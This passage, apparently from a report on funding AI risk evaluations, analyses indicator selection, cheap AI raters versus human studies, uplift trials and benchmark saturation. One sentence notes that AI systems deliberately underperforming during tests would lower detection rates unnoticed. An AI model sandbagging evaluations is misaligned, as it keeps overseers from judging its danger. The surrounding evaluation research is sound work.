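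Finding the best set by a cleverer method is also hard. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the decision value of a given set can be intractable, including when the measurements are independent once the truth is known. Twenty indicators that each raise an alarm or stay silent can produce about a million combinations of results, and each extra indicator doubles the number. Choosing the best set is harder still, and belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than the usual difficult ones. These results concern worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how hard the problem is for a particular short list. *Sensor placement for municipal water networks* (2010) describes real water networks for which exact methods work well, because the basic form of the problem has a convenient structure.

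### Choosing a set in practice

Many AI funders will have few enough candidate indicators to evaluate every possible set instead of using greedy selection. Twenty candidates have 15,504 possible sets of five, and five alarm-or-silence indicators have 32 combinations of results, so a computer can calculate the decision value of every set in seconds. Estimating how often each combination would occur with and without the hazard is harder. For each set, this takes ten numbers if the indicators' errors are independent (a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate for each indicator), but a full description takes 62 if they are not. For a short list, better estimates of shared errors will usually improve the choice more than a better algorithm would.

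With a longer list, the funder can add bundles of indicators to the candidates, treating each bundle as a single item with a combined price. Thirty indicators have 435 pairs, and a funder who includes them all would find the two weak indicators immediately, but pairs can miss useful larger sets. For example, three independent indicators with 56% sensitivity and 40% false alarms are worth about $253,000 together, although any two of them are worth nothing. Checking all 4,060 sets of three would find them, but the number of bundles soon becomes too large to check. Subject experts can suggest larger bundles, such as tests of every step in one kind of attack.

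Another approach is to select indicators using a submodular objective, such as coverage or the expected fall in entropy, and then calculate the decision value of the chosen set. In the example where greedy selection failed, each weak indicator removes about 4% of the entropy and the one that rarely goes off removes 0.3%. A funder who used entropy would pick the two weak indicators, which are the best pair. But with money for only one indicator, they would pick a weak one, which has no decision value on its own, so the final check of decision value is essential. It also helps to produce several sets, for example one by entropy, one by coverage and one by decision value, and compare them all on decision value.

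The funder can then try to improve any set by swapping one member at a time for each indicator left out and keeping any change that helps. In the coverage example, replacing A with C turns the greedy pair of A and B into the best pair. Trying these swaps takes little computation, but like greedy selection, it can miss improvements that require two changes at once.

### Planning for the worst case

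The methods described so far maximise an average over scenarios. A weighted average of submodular goals is also submodular, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee. But a set of indicators with a high average may be useless in one scenario. Suppose a funder can afford any one of three portfolios, and the next serious threat is equally likely to come from biology, from hacking or from a small developer that few people are watching. The table shows the losses each portfolio would prevent, in millions of dollars.

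| Portfolio | Biology | Hacking | Small developer | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The specialised portfolio has the best average but prevents nothing if the threat comes from a small developer. A funder who wants to maximise the worst-case outcome would choose the even portfolio, giving up $3 million on average to gain $4 million in that scenario.

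Regret is how far a portfolio falls short of the best of the three in a given scenario. The mixed portfolio has the smallest maximum regret, and choosing it costs only $1 million in average value. Philadelphia used smallest maximum regret as one of two rules for comparing its designs. The team found the best set of sensors for each of four kinds of contamination, tested every set against all four, and looked for the one that never fell far short of the best. The other rule combined the shortfalls in all four scenarios, so it put less weight on the largest one.

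The average value given up by choosing the even portfolio depends on the probabilities. If the chance of a threat from a small developer were only 1%, with the rest split almost equally between biology and hacking, the amount given up would be about $6.4 million instead of $3 million. Worst-case selection makes most sense when nobody can defend any set of probabilities, or when the loss in the worst scenario would be irreversible.

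The worst-case rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of scenarios, since one extreme scenario can determine the choice. If no affordable indicator would help in that scenario, every portfolio has a worst case of zero and the rule cannot distinguish between them. Comparing portfolios by regret still can, because they all have zero regret in that scenario and the choice then depends on the others. Another compromise is to average over the worst 5% of scenarios, which Hart and colleagues' toolkit reports alongside the mean and the maximum.

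Greedy selection does not work directly for the worst case. If there are two threats and each indicator detects only one, the worst-case saving stays at zero whichever indicator the funder picks first, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing between them. The funder can instead set a target for every scenario, ignore any saving above it, and add up the capped savings. With a target of $3 million, the specialised portfolio scores 3 + 3 + 0, or 6, while the mixed and even portfolios both reach the maximum of 9. The funder can then choose the mixed one for its higher average. If the saving in each scenario is submodular, the capped total is too, so greedy selection can look for sets that meet the target, although it may need more indicators than the smallest such set. Raising the target step by step also shows how much average value the funder gives up for each extra million dollars of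 worst-case protection.

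## Dividing money between human studies and cheap proxies

A funder who has chosen which dangers to monitor still has to decide how to measure them. The funder may prefer a human study, but one can cost millions, so a cheap automated test often serves as a proxy. In one simple case, where both methods can rate the same items, the funder can calculate exactly how much to spend on each.

### Mixing cheap and costly ratings

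Suppose an institute wants to know what share of a model's answers to dangerous questions would work in practice. Specialists can judge an answer for $100. Another AI model can judge it for $1 but makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best way to combine two such raters. The cheap rater scores every item, and a random fraction of the items also goes to the costly one:

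Estimate = the average over all items of [*G* + *K* × (*H* − *G*) ÷ *π*]

Here *G* is the cheap score, *H* is the specialists' costly score, and *π* is the probability that an item goes to the specialists. *K* is 1 if the item goes to them and 0 if it doesn't. When *π* is 5%, each correction counts 20 times because each item the specialists score represents 20 items. If the cheap rater approves 60% of the answers, and the specialists' scores average 8 points lower on the ones they see, the estimate is about 52%.

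This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, however poor the cheap rater is. A poor rater only makes it noisier. The method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of trusted observations with many machine predictions. Earlier versions took the ratio of costly to cheap ratings as given, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues find the ratio that minimizes error for a fixed budget.

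The answer depends on the relative prices and on *m*, the cheap rater's average squared error as a share of the variance of the costly ratings. A perfect proxy has an *m* of zero. One with an *m* of 100% is no better than giving every item the same average score. If *c* is the cheap rater's price divided by the costly rater's, the best fraction to send to the costly rater is:

*π* = √[*c* × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)]

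The next table applies this to the institute's prices. All three plans give equally precise estimates.

| | Specialists only | Proxy with *m* = 20% | Proxy with *m* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the proxy scores | 0 | 4,800 | 3,100 |
| Answers the specialists score | 1,000 | 240 | 930 |
| Fraction sent to specialists | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $28,800 | $96,100 |
| Saving | – | 71% | 4% |

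A proxy's accuracy matters more here than its price. Halving the price of the better proxy would raise the saving from 71% to 74%, while halving its squared error would raise it to 83%. Even a free proxy could save no more than 80% in the middle column and 10% in the last.

According to the paper's formula, the proxy is useless once *m* reaches 1/(1 + *c*), which is 99% at these prices, and the specialists should then score everything. But the formula only compares plans that pay for the proxy. An institute that can leave the proxy out should do so once *m* passes [(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*)]², or 96%. The gap is larger for more expensive proxies. If the proxy costs a quarter as much as the specialists, the formula's limit is 80%, but the proxy saves money only when *m* is below 36%.

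The institute can save more if it knows which answers the proxy tends to misjudge. The best plan is to send each answer to the specialists with a probability proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. Suppose the better proxy has an *m* of 4% on half the answers and 36% on the other half, which still averages 20%. The specialists should then see about 2% of the first half and 7% of the second, and the saving rises from 71% to 76%.

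### Savings on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,073 pairs of answers from two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, to estimate how often GPT-4's answer was better. The costly rating was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by one of Google's Gemini models. The cheap rating came from a much smaller model that the team had trained to predict those verdicts. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the version of the method that targets hard items needed about 40% of the budget required with the costly rater alone. It needed about 50% on a subset limited to pairs where the small model's confidence was highest or lowest.

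These cases are favourable because both raters were language models and the team could estimate *m* in advance from comparisons between other chatbots. When the researchers lacked such data, they had the costly rater score the first 200 items to find out how accurate the cheap one was, and the gains were smaller. In the institute's example, 200 answers would be most of the 240 the specialists need to see, though their scores would still count towards the estimate.

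The gains were also small on Seahorse, a collection of summaries in several languages with human ratings, because the cheap rater was too inaccurate. Even knowing exactly where it went wrong did not help much. On several datasets, targeting the hard items was little better than checking at random, because the cheap rater's confidence did not predict its mistakes well. A funder should therefore pay for a small pilot before assuming that an automated judge will save money, and may do well to start with random checks.

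### Why the formula does not extend to a portfolio

A benchmark measures what a model gets right, while a human uplift study measures what people achieve with the model's help, so nobody can send 5% of the benchmark's questions to the uplift study. Both can test the same model, but very few models have been through both. Angelopoulos and colleagues could use 200 items to learn how the cheap and costly ratings were related. For novices in a biology laboratory, a funder has one large trial, and its participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so it doesn't provide a separate result for each model.

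Random checking doesn't solve the problem either. A funder could run human studies on two of next year's 20 leading models, chosen at random, and use the results to correct the benchmark scores of the other 18. This would give an unbiased estimate of average uplift across the 20 models, but an official deciding about one model needs an estimate for that model.

The funder has to assume some relationship between scores and uplift instead. Suppose human studies exist for three models that scored 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark, and the funder fits a straight line to the results to predict the uplift from new models. Suppose also that individual models typically miss the true line by *s*. The typical prediction error, by the standard formula, is then 1.15*s* for a new model that scores 50 but 2.4*s* for one that scores 80. Human studies of two more models that scored 45 and 55 would reduce the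 error at 80 only to 2.2*s*. A single study of the model that scored 80 would reduce it to 1.35*s* for later models with similar scores. The next human study should therefore usually cover a model near the frontier.

Even these errors are too small if the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift changes. New models may be better at interpreting photographs of an experiment, or users may get better at asking for help, and either could raise uplift without changing a score on written questions. Training on material that resembles the benchmark could raise scores without raising uplift. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

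Human studies also have to measure the same thing before a funder can plot them on one trend line. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that advanced AI evaluation has almost no established standards, and that some researchers use "uplift" for any improvement in human performance while others use it only for harmful tasks. A funder may learn less about the trend from two studies that define success differently than from one study repeated with a new model.

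### One study for several proxies

A human study can be worth funding even when no single decision would justify it, because one result can show how to interpret several proxies. Suppose the official in the running example has a benchmark but doesn't know whether it detects the hazard. It has a 50% chance of working like the earlier test, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. Otherwise, it raises an alarm 20% of the time whether or not the hazard is present.

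If the benchmark works, it is worth $4.6 million. If it doesn't, acting on its alarms loses $2 million on average, because 20% of the time the official pays $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. An official who thinks the two cases are equally likely should still act on an alarm, and gains $1.3 million on average. A human study that settled the question would let the official ignore the benchmark if it doesn't work. That would raise the average gain to $2.3 million, so the study is worth $1 million to this official.

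The eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At that price, the official should not buy the study. But if three officials face separate hazards of this kind, each with a different benchmark, and one study would establish what all three benchmarks mean, the study is worth $3 million and has a net value of $1.1 million.

| Benchmarks the study settles | Value of the study | Net value at a cost of $1.9 million |
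|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | −$0.9 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $1.1 million |

The case for the study depends on how far its result carries over from one benchmark to another. If the study is certain to settle the first benchmark, it must have at least a 45% chance of settling each of the other two to pay for itself. A trial in a biology laboratory probably provides good evidence about benchmarks on virology and laboratory methods, but weaker evidence about one on chemical weapons. The METR researcher who helped run the trial and wrote about it thinks it offers insights into many kinds of threat, partly because benchmark scores in different fields are highly correlated. But the officials need to know the gap between score and uplift, and correlated scores don't show that this gap is the same in every field.

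The study also has to be accurate. If its result for each benchmark has a 20% chance of being wrong, the study is worth only $340,000 per benchmark. It would then need to recalibrate six benchmarks to justify its cost, and one flaw in its design could mislead all six officials. When several proxies depend on the same human study, there is a strong case for paying for more participants or a better measure of success.

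### A laboratory trial against the benchmarks

When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025, benchmarks already suggested that AI could be a great help. One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The success rates, as reported by Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, were:

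| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The last row was the main result, and it reflects only five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual, lower rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

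How much a funder learned from the trial depends on what the funder believed beforehand. Four successes among 77 people are only about three times as likely if the true success rate with AI is 5% as if it is 10%, so the trial can't reliably distinguish no effect from a doubling and is weak evidence on whether AI helped at all. The median forecast for the AI group had been 27%, or about 21 successes. Four successes are more than 100,000 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 27%, so the trial is very strong evidence against the large effect that many experts had expected.

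A combined analysis of all five tasks gives a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Partial measures like these need fewer participants than the main result. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would need about 340 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. Detecting the difference seen in the cell-growing task would take fewer than 150. But growing cells is further from making a dangerous virus than the main result is, so the saving comes from using a proxy inside the human study.

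*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, goes further and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators are not currently using them for a single yes-or-no decision. That is reasonable advice for a pilot, but an official with an action threshold does face such a decision, and a few descriptions may not shift the official's probability estimate enough to change the decision.

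Description did prove valuable in the larger trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to see why so few had assembled DNA. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had passed the planning stage, which takes place entirely at a computer. Because only 12 eventually succeeded, the problem seemed to be a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had started their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.

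The reanalysis makes the trial's main result less reassuring about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. But the reanalysis also shows how a human study can produce better proxies. The transcripts show where bad advice stopped people from making progress. An institute can cheaply ask each new model the same questions, including the vague and badly worded ones that novices ask. This would test only the planning, so a later human study would still have to measure the manual work.

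The trial's price was not unusual. METR's researcher estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A benchmark can test many more models than a trial can for the same money, but the researcher points out that models tend to beat the experts on a new benchmark within months, after which it is much less useful for ruling out danger. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert on the virology test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some harder ones still are.

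Staff time may be harder to find than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and METR's researcher thinks the main obstacle is the shortage of people who can run such studies. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model with participants already recruited is fairly simple. A funder who pays for a permanent team should therefore spend less on each later trial than one who starts from nothing every time.

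### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's experiments with software developers show that a human study can lose its validity between one round and the next. In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. That August, METR began a second study with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer AI tools, but paid only $50 an hour (METR, 2026).

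| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but METR considers them very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes that developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed.

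Withholding tasks can distort the result badly. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on tasks that make up 30% of a developer's work, and 10% on the rest, for a true average of 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that gain most, the study will measure a saving of 19%, and if the developer withholds all of them, it will measure 10%. Adding more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 25%.

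*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* offers some evidence that the missing tasks matter. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were withholding tasks of this kind, and the ones they did submit may not have been the most extreme.

Paying each participant a third as much can make a larger study affordable, and this one had more than three times as many developers. But if low pay drives away the people who benefit most from AI, it also makes the results less valid. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks but might lead even more of them to refuse to participate.

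Another solution is to drop the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose an easier task. However, the result only compares the two models and doesn't show how much either of them helps. That is enough for tracking progress, but an official whose threshold depends on the total effect of AI would also need an older study that included a group without AI.

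Biology trials may have the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting on chemical and biological tests, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that much of the ordinary internet is changing too. If a quarter of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference shrinks by a quarter. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI to help with the study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Keeping a control group from using AI may become harder as people come to depend on it for everyday work.

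### Frequent tests or rarer human studies

Cheap measures are most convincing when they track change. If a survey always exaggerates the benefit of AI by the same proportion, it will still show correctly how fast the benefit is growing. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first estimate covers the same period as the experiment in which AI slowed developers down, but the two are not directly comparable, since the survey asked different people about value and the experiment measured time. METR also sees reasons to doubt the size of the survey's figures. One is that its own staff, who know how far people can misjudge the benefit, gave the lowest answers of any group. The upward trend is easier to believe than the levels, provided the exaggeration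 has not grown as AI became more popular.

Counting output is another cheap option. Kwa (2026) starts from a report that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and concludes that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. The code count costs almost nothing to update, so it might make sense to fund a small study of how code quality has changed, which would improve the interpretation of every later count.

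Speed is the strongest argument for proxies. Benchmark scores are available within days, but the laboratory trial's results appeared nearly eight months after it began, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Help with laboratory work may not improve as fast, but by the time a slow study is published, few people may still use the models it tested.

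To see what delay costs, suppose the $100 million loss in the running example builds up evenly over a year, and the precaution prevents only the part that has not yet happened. A benchmark with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms gives its result immediately and is worth $4.6 million. A human study that is always right but takes longer is worth:

| Months until the result | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
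|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a perfect study | $8.0 million | $6.3 million | $4.7 million | $3.0 million | $1.3 million | 0 |

The perfect study is therefore better than the imperfect benchmark only if it takes less than about four months. A result that arrives after the tested model is obsolete has no value for decisions about that model, unless people are still using it. It can still help interpret the next model's benchmark scores, but only if the relationship between scores and uplift has stayed about the same.

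Proxies can also cover more threats and developers for the same money. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would take 38% of CAISSI's $10 million budget, though only about 5% of AISI's, and would cover only one kind of threat. An institute with a small budget and many developers to watch will usually have to rely on benchmarks for most of them. Studies like Zhang's, in which novices answer benchmark questions with and without AI, are a compromise. They test whether novices can get useful help from a model, but not whether they can do the manual work.

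Human studies are worth their higher price when experts agree about a model's scores but disagree about what the scores mean, and when the answer would change a decision. This was true of biology in 2025, when models outscored specialists but there was no good evidence on whether this would help a novice. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of a major outbreak fell into a noticeably narrower range after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. But the trial is still a proxy for the harm. The median forecaster would put the annual risk of an outbreak at 1.3% if half the participants in such a trial completed the core tasks, because an attacker would face many obstacles that the trial leaves out.

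METR's researcher proposes running human trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which would continue to test every model in between. Whether that is the right interval depends on how quickly a trial's lessons go out of date. Suppose a trial recalibrates three benchmarks, as in the earlier example, and the benefit starts at $500,000 a month and falls steadily to zero over a year, for a total of $3 million. If each trial replaces the lessons of the one before, the interval with the largest average net value is:

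Best interval = √(2 × cost of a trial × months until its lessons expire ÷ initial benefit per month)

At $1.9 million per trial, the best interval between trials is about nine and a half months, with a net value of $1.2 million a year. Running a trial every six months would reduce that value to $0.7 million. If an experienced team can repeat the trial for $750,000, the best interval falls to six months. Faster progress in AI would make each trial's lessons expire sooner, which is a reason to run trials more often but also makes each one worth less. If the lessons expired after six months, a $1.9 million trial would return only $1.5 million, so it would not be worth running.

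The proposal also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected from its benchmark scores, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who has them can run the model. A human study of such a model is therefore worth far more before publication than after, and a funder who can't get one in time has reason to set a lower action threshold for the benchmark.

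## Moving tests as AI advances and dropping worn-out indicators

A test that separates dangerous AI systems from harmless ones this year may not do so next year, because the systems improve while the test stays the same. Funders therefore have to keep deciding where to add new tests and when to stop paying for old ones.

### Tests along a scale of danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, arrange tests along a single scale, on which a higher level means a more severe danger. Each part of the scale has a rate at which tests detect danger of that level. They call this rate test sensitivity, but "detection rate" is a clearer name because the rate can be greater than 1, unlike a probability such as the 80% in the running example. If a system has passed through a stretch of the scale *w* levels wide, where the detection rate is *r*, the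 chance that some test in that stretch detects the danger is 1 − e^(−*rw*). Over one level, a rate of 2 gives an 86% chance and a rate of 0.5 gives 39%.

The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. It is a lower bound, because the system may have abilities that every test missed.

Now suppose officials want to know when systems cross a particular danger threshold. They miss the crossing completely if no test above the threshold detects anything, even after systems have reached the top of the scale:

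Chance of a miss = e^(−*A*), where *A* is the sum over all stretches above the threshold of [detection rate × width]

In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and systems gain one level per time step. The detection lag is the number of steps from when systems cross the threshold to the first test result that shows it.

| Detection rate | Chance of a miss | Average lag when detected | Average steps undetected |
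|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.8 |

The last two rows represent evaluators who lacked the resources to build tests for the more severe dangers. In the bottom row, *A* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 41%.

The testing has become worse, even though the average lag has fallen from 1.5 steps to 1.27. The paper's average covers only the crossings that some test eventually detects, so it leaves out the many late detections that have turned into misses. The last column corrects for this by counting a miss as five undetected steps. A funder who judges a testing programme by its average lag should also ask for the chance of a miss.

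The chance of a miss depends only on the total amount of testing above the threshold, but the lag also depends on where the tests are. Suppose the evaluators in the bottom row have the budget to raise the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.5 over two levels. This cuts the chance of a miss from 41% to 18% whether they choose levels 6 to 8 or levels 8 to 10. But the crossing goes undetected for an average of 2.0 steps if they choose levels 6 to 8 and 2.5 if they choose levels 8 to 10, so testing closer to the threshold is the better use of the budget.

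### Near the frontier or far above it

Bova and colleagues advise funders to split each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier (the level today's systems seem to have reached) and tests for more severe dangers.

If evaluators spend the whole budget on tests near the estimated frontier, the estimate falls further and further behind the actual frontier. The estimate is already too low when they use it to place the next tests, so they place those tests too low as well. Evaluators who assume that past trends will continue may also be slow to notice when danger starts to rise faster.

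Putting all the money into tests far above the frontier has a different drawback. Suppose the detection rate is only 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it. The chance of missing the crossing is then negligible, and the average lag is about 1.4 steps. But when systems are at level 5 and about to cross the threshold, the average estimate of their danger is only about 1.1. Officials would have almost no warning that the threshold was near and no time to prepare. If they had set the threshold too high, they would also miss harm that was possible below it.

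How far ahead to build a test depends on how long it takes to make. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy. If systems gain one level every four months, an institute that needs five months to build a test should aim it at least 1.25 levels above the true frontier. The estimated frontier is about 0.5 levels below the true one at a detection rate of 2 and about 1.8 levels below it at a rate of 0.5, so the institute should aim about 1.8 levels above the estimate in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Institutes with weak tests must build further ahead because they know less about where the frontier is.

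According to Bova and colleagues, an institute that starts late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger, and it has fewer past results to use in deciding where new tests should go.

### Where the model is weakest

The single scale is a strong simplification. A model can be excellent at hacking and poor at biology, and several moderate abilities may be more dangerous together than one severe ability. A funder could use a separate scale for each kind of threat, but this would still not measure the danger of combined abilities.

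The levels also need a unit. The nearest real equivalent is probably METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a funder, this means that several tests within the 2-to-30-minute range may largely duplicate each other, and that a steady rise in the horizon need not mean steady progress.

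Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never detect a danger that isn't there. This assumption matters because the estimate depends on the single most alarming result. If an institute runs 20 tests above a system's true level, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false detection, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make the system look more dangerous than it is. An institute with many tests would need to confirm its most alarming result before anyone acted on it.

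Nobody has measured detection rates for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, but could not convert the reported success rates into detection rates. Systems that deliberately underperform during tests would lower the true rates without anyone noticing. The numbers in the table can therefore be used to compare testing strategies, but not to predict how late a real warning would be.

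### The price of a late alarm

In the running example, the test with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms is worth $4.6 million if the precaution prevents the whole $100 million loss. If the alarm comes so late that the precaution prevents only half the loss, the official still expects to spend $3.4 million on precautions and lose $2 million to hazards the test misses. But the hazards it catches now cost another $4 million on average, because half of each loss still happens. The total is $9.4 million, compared with $10 million without the test, so the test is worth only $0.6 million.

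If the precaution still prevents a share *e* of the loss when the alarm comes, the general formula is:

Value of an indicator = *ps*(*eL* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*fC*

With the example's figures, this is $8 million × *e* minus $3.4 million. The test is worthless if the precaution prevents less than 42.5% of the loss, because the official would not act on an alarm. Above that threshold, each percentage point of effectiveness is worth $80,000, the same as a percentage point of sensitivity when the alarm is on time. A funder can therefore compare a faster test directly with a more accurate one.

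Suppose the precaution loses 20 percentage points of effectiveness with each step of delay. With the average lag of 0.5 steps, it prevents 90% of the loss and the test is worth $3.8 million. With a lag of 1.5 steps, it prevents 70% and the test is worth $2.2 million. If sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, the official should pay up to $1.6 million for denser testing that removes one step of lag. Responding one step sooner after the alarm would be worth the same amount and might be cheaper.

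### How an indicator wears out

An indicator can lose its value even if it remains cheap and carefully run. Saturation is the most visible cause. Suppose a benchmark raises an alarm when a model solves half its problems. As models improve, more of them pass that mark, including many that pose no hazard. If the benchmark raises an alarm 98% of the time when the hazard is present and 90% of the time when it is absent, an alarm increases the probability of the hazard only from 10% to 10.8%. The official waits whatever the result, so running the benchmark has no value.

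The benchmark loses its value well before that point. With sensitivity at 98%, it is worth $6.0 million at a false-alarm rate of 10%, $2.4 million at 30%, and nothing above about 44%. A funder who waits to drop it until nearly every model passes will therefore have paid for a worthless benchmark for some time.

The same benchmark could still help an official who initially puts the probability of the hazard at 40% and would otherwise buy the precaution. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 12% and the official can save the $20 million. This happens only 7% of the time, but it makes the benchmark worth $560,000.

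FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how fast a test can saturate. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet, says that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. Epoch predicted on its website at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

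The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 remaining problems, two of which are public. Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of the other 41, and Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2% matches 37. The two models are three problems apart, and the next model can improve on Astra by only one.

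Raising the alarm threshold helps while there is still room at the top of the scale. After that, the funder needs harder questions, which can be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests whether AI systems can settle 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. The new test therefore could not yet distinguish between most of the systems, although Tier 4 had already become too easy to show much difference between the best ones. On the danger scale, the detection rate is low in the gap between the two tests.

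Training on the test is another cause, since it can raise scores without an equal gain in real ability. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and the person who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts. But anyone who relies on the scores has to trust that the developer did not train on the problems.

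Keeping the questions secret helps only partly. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers gradually learn which skills each benchmark rewards. Private questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Developers could still work out from their scores which skills were worth improving. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice.

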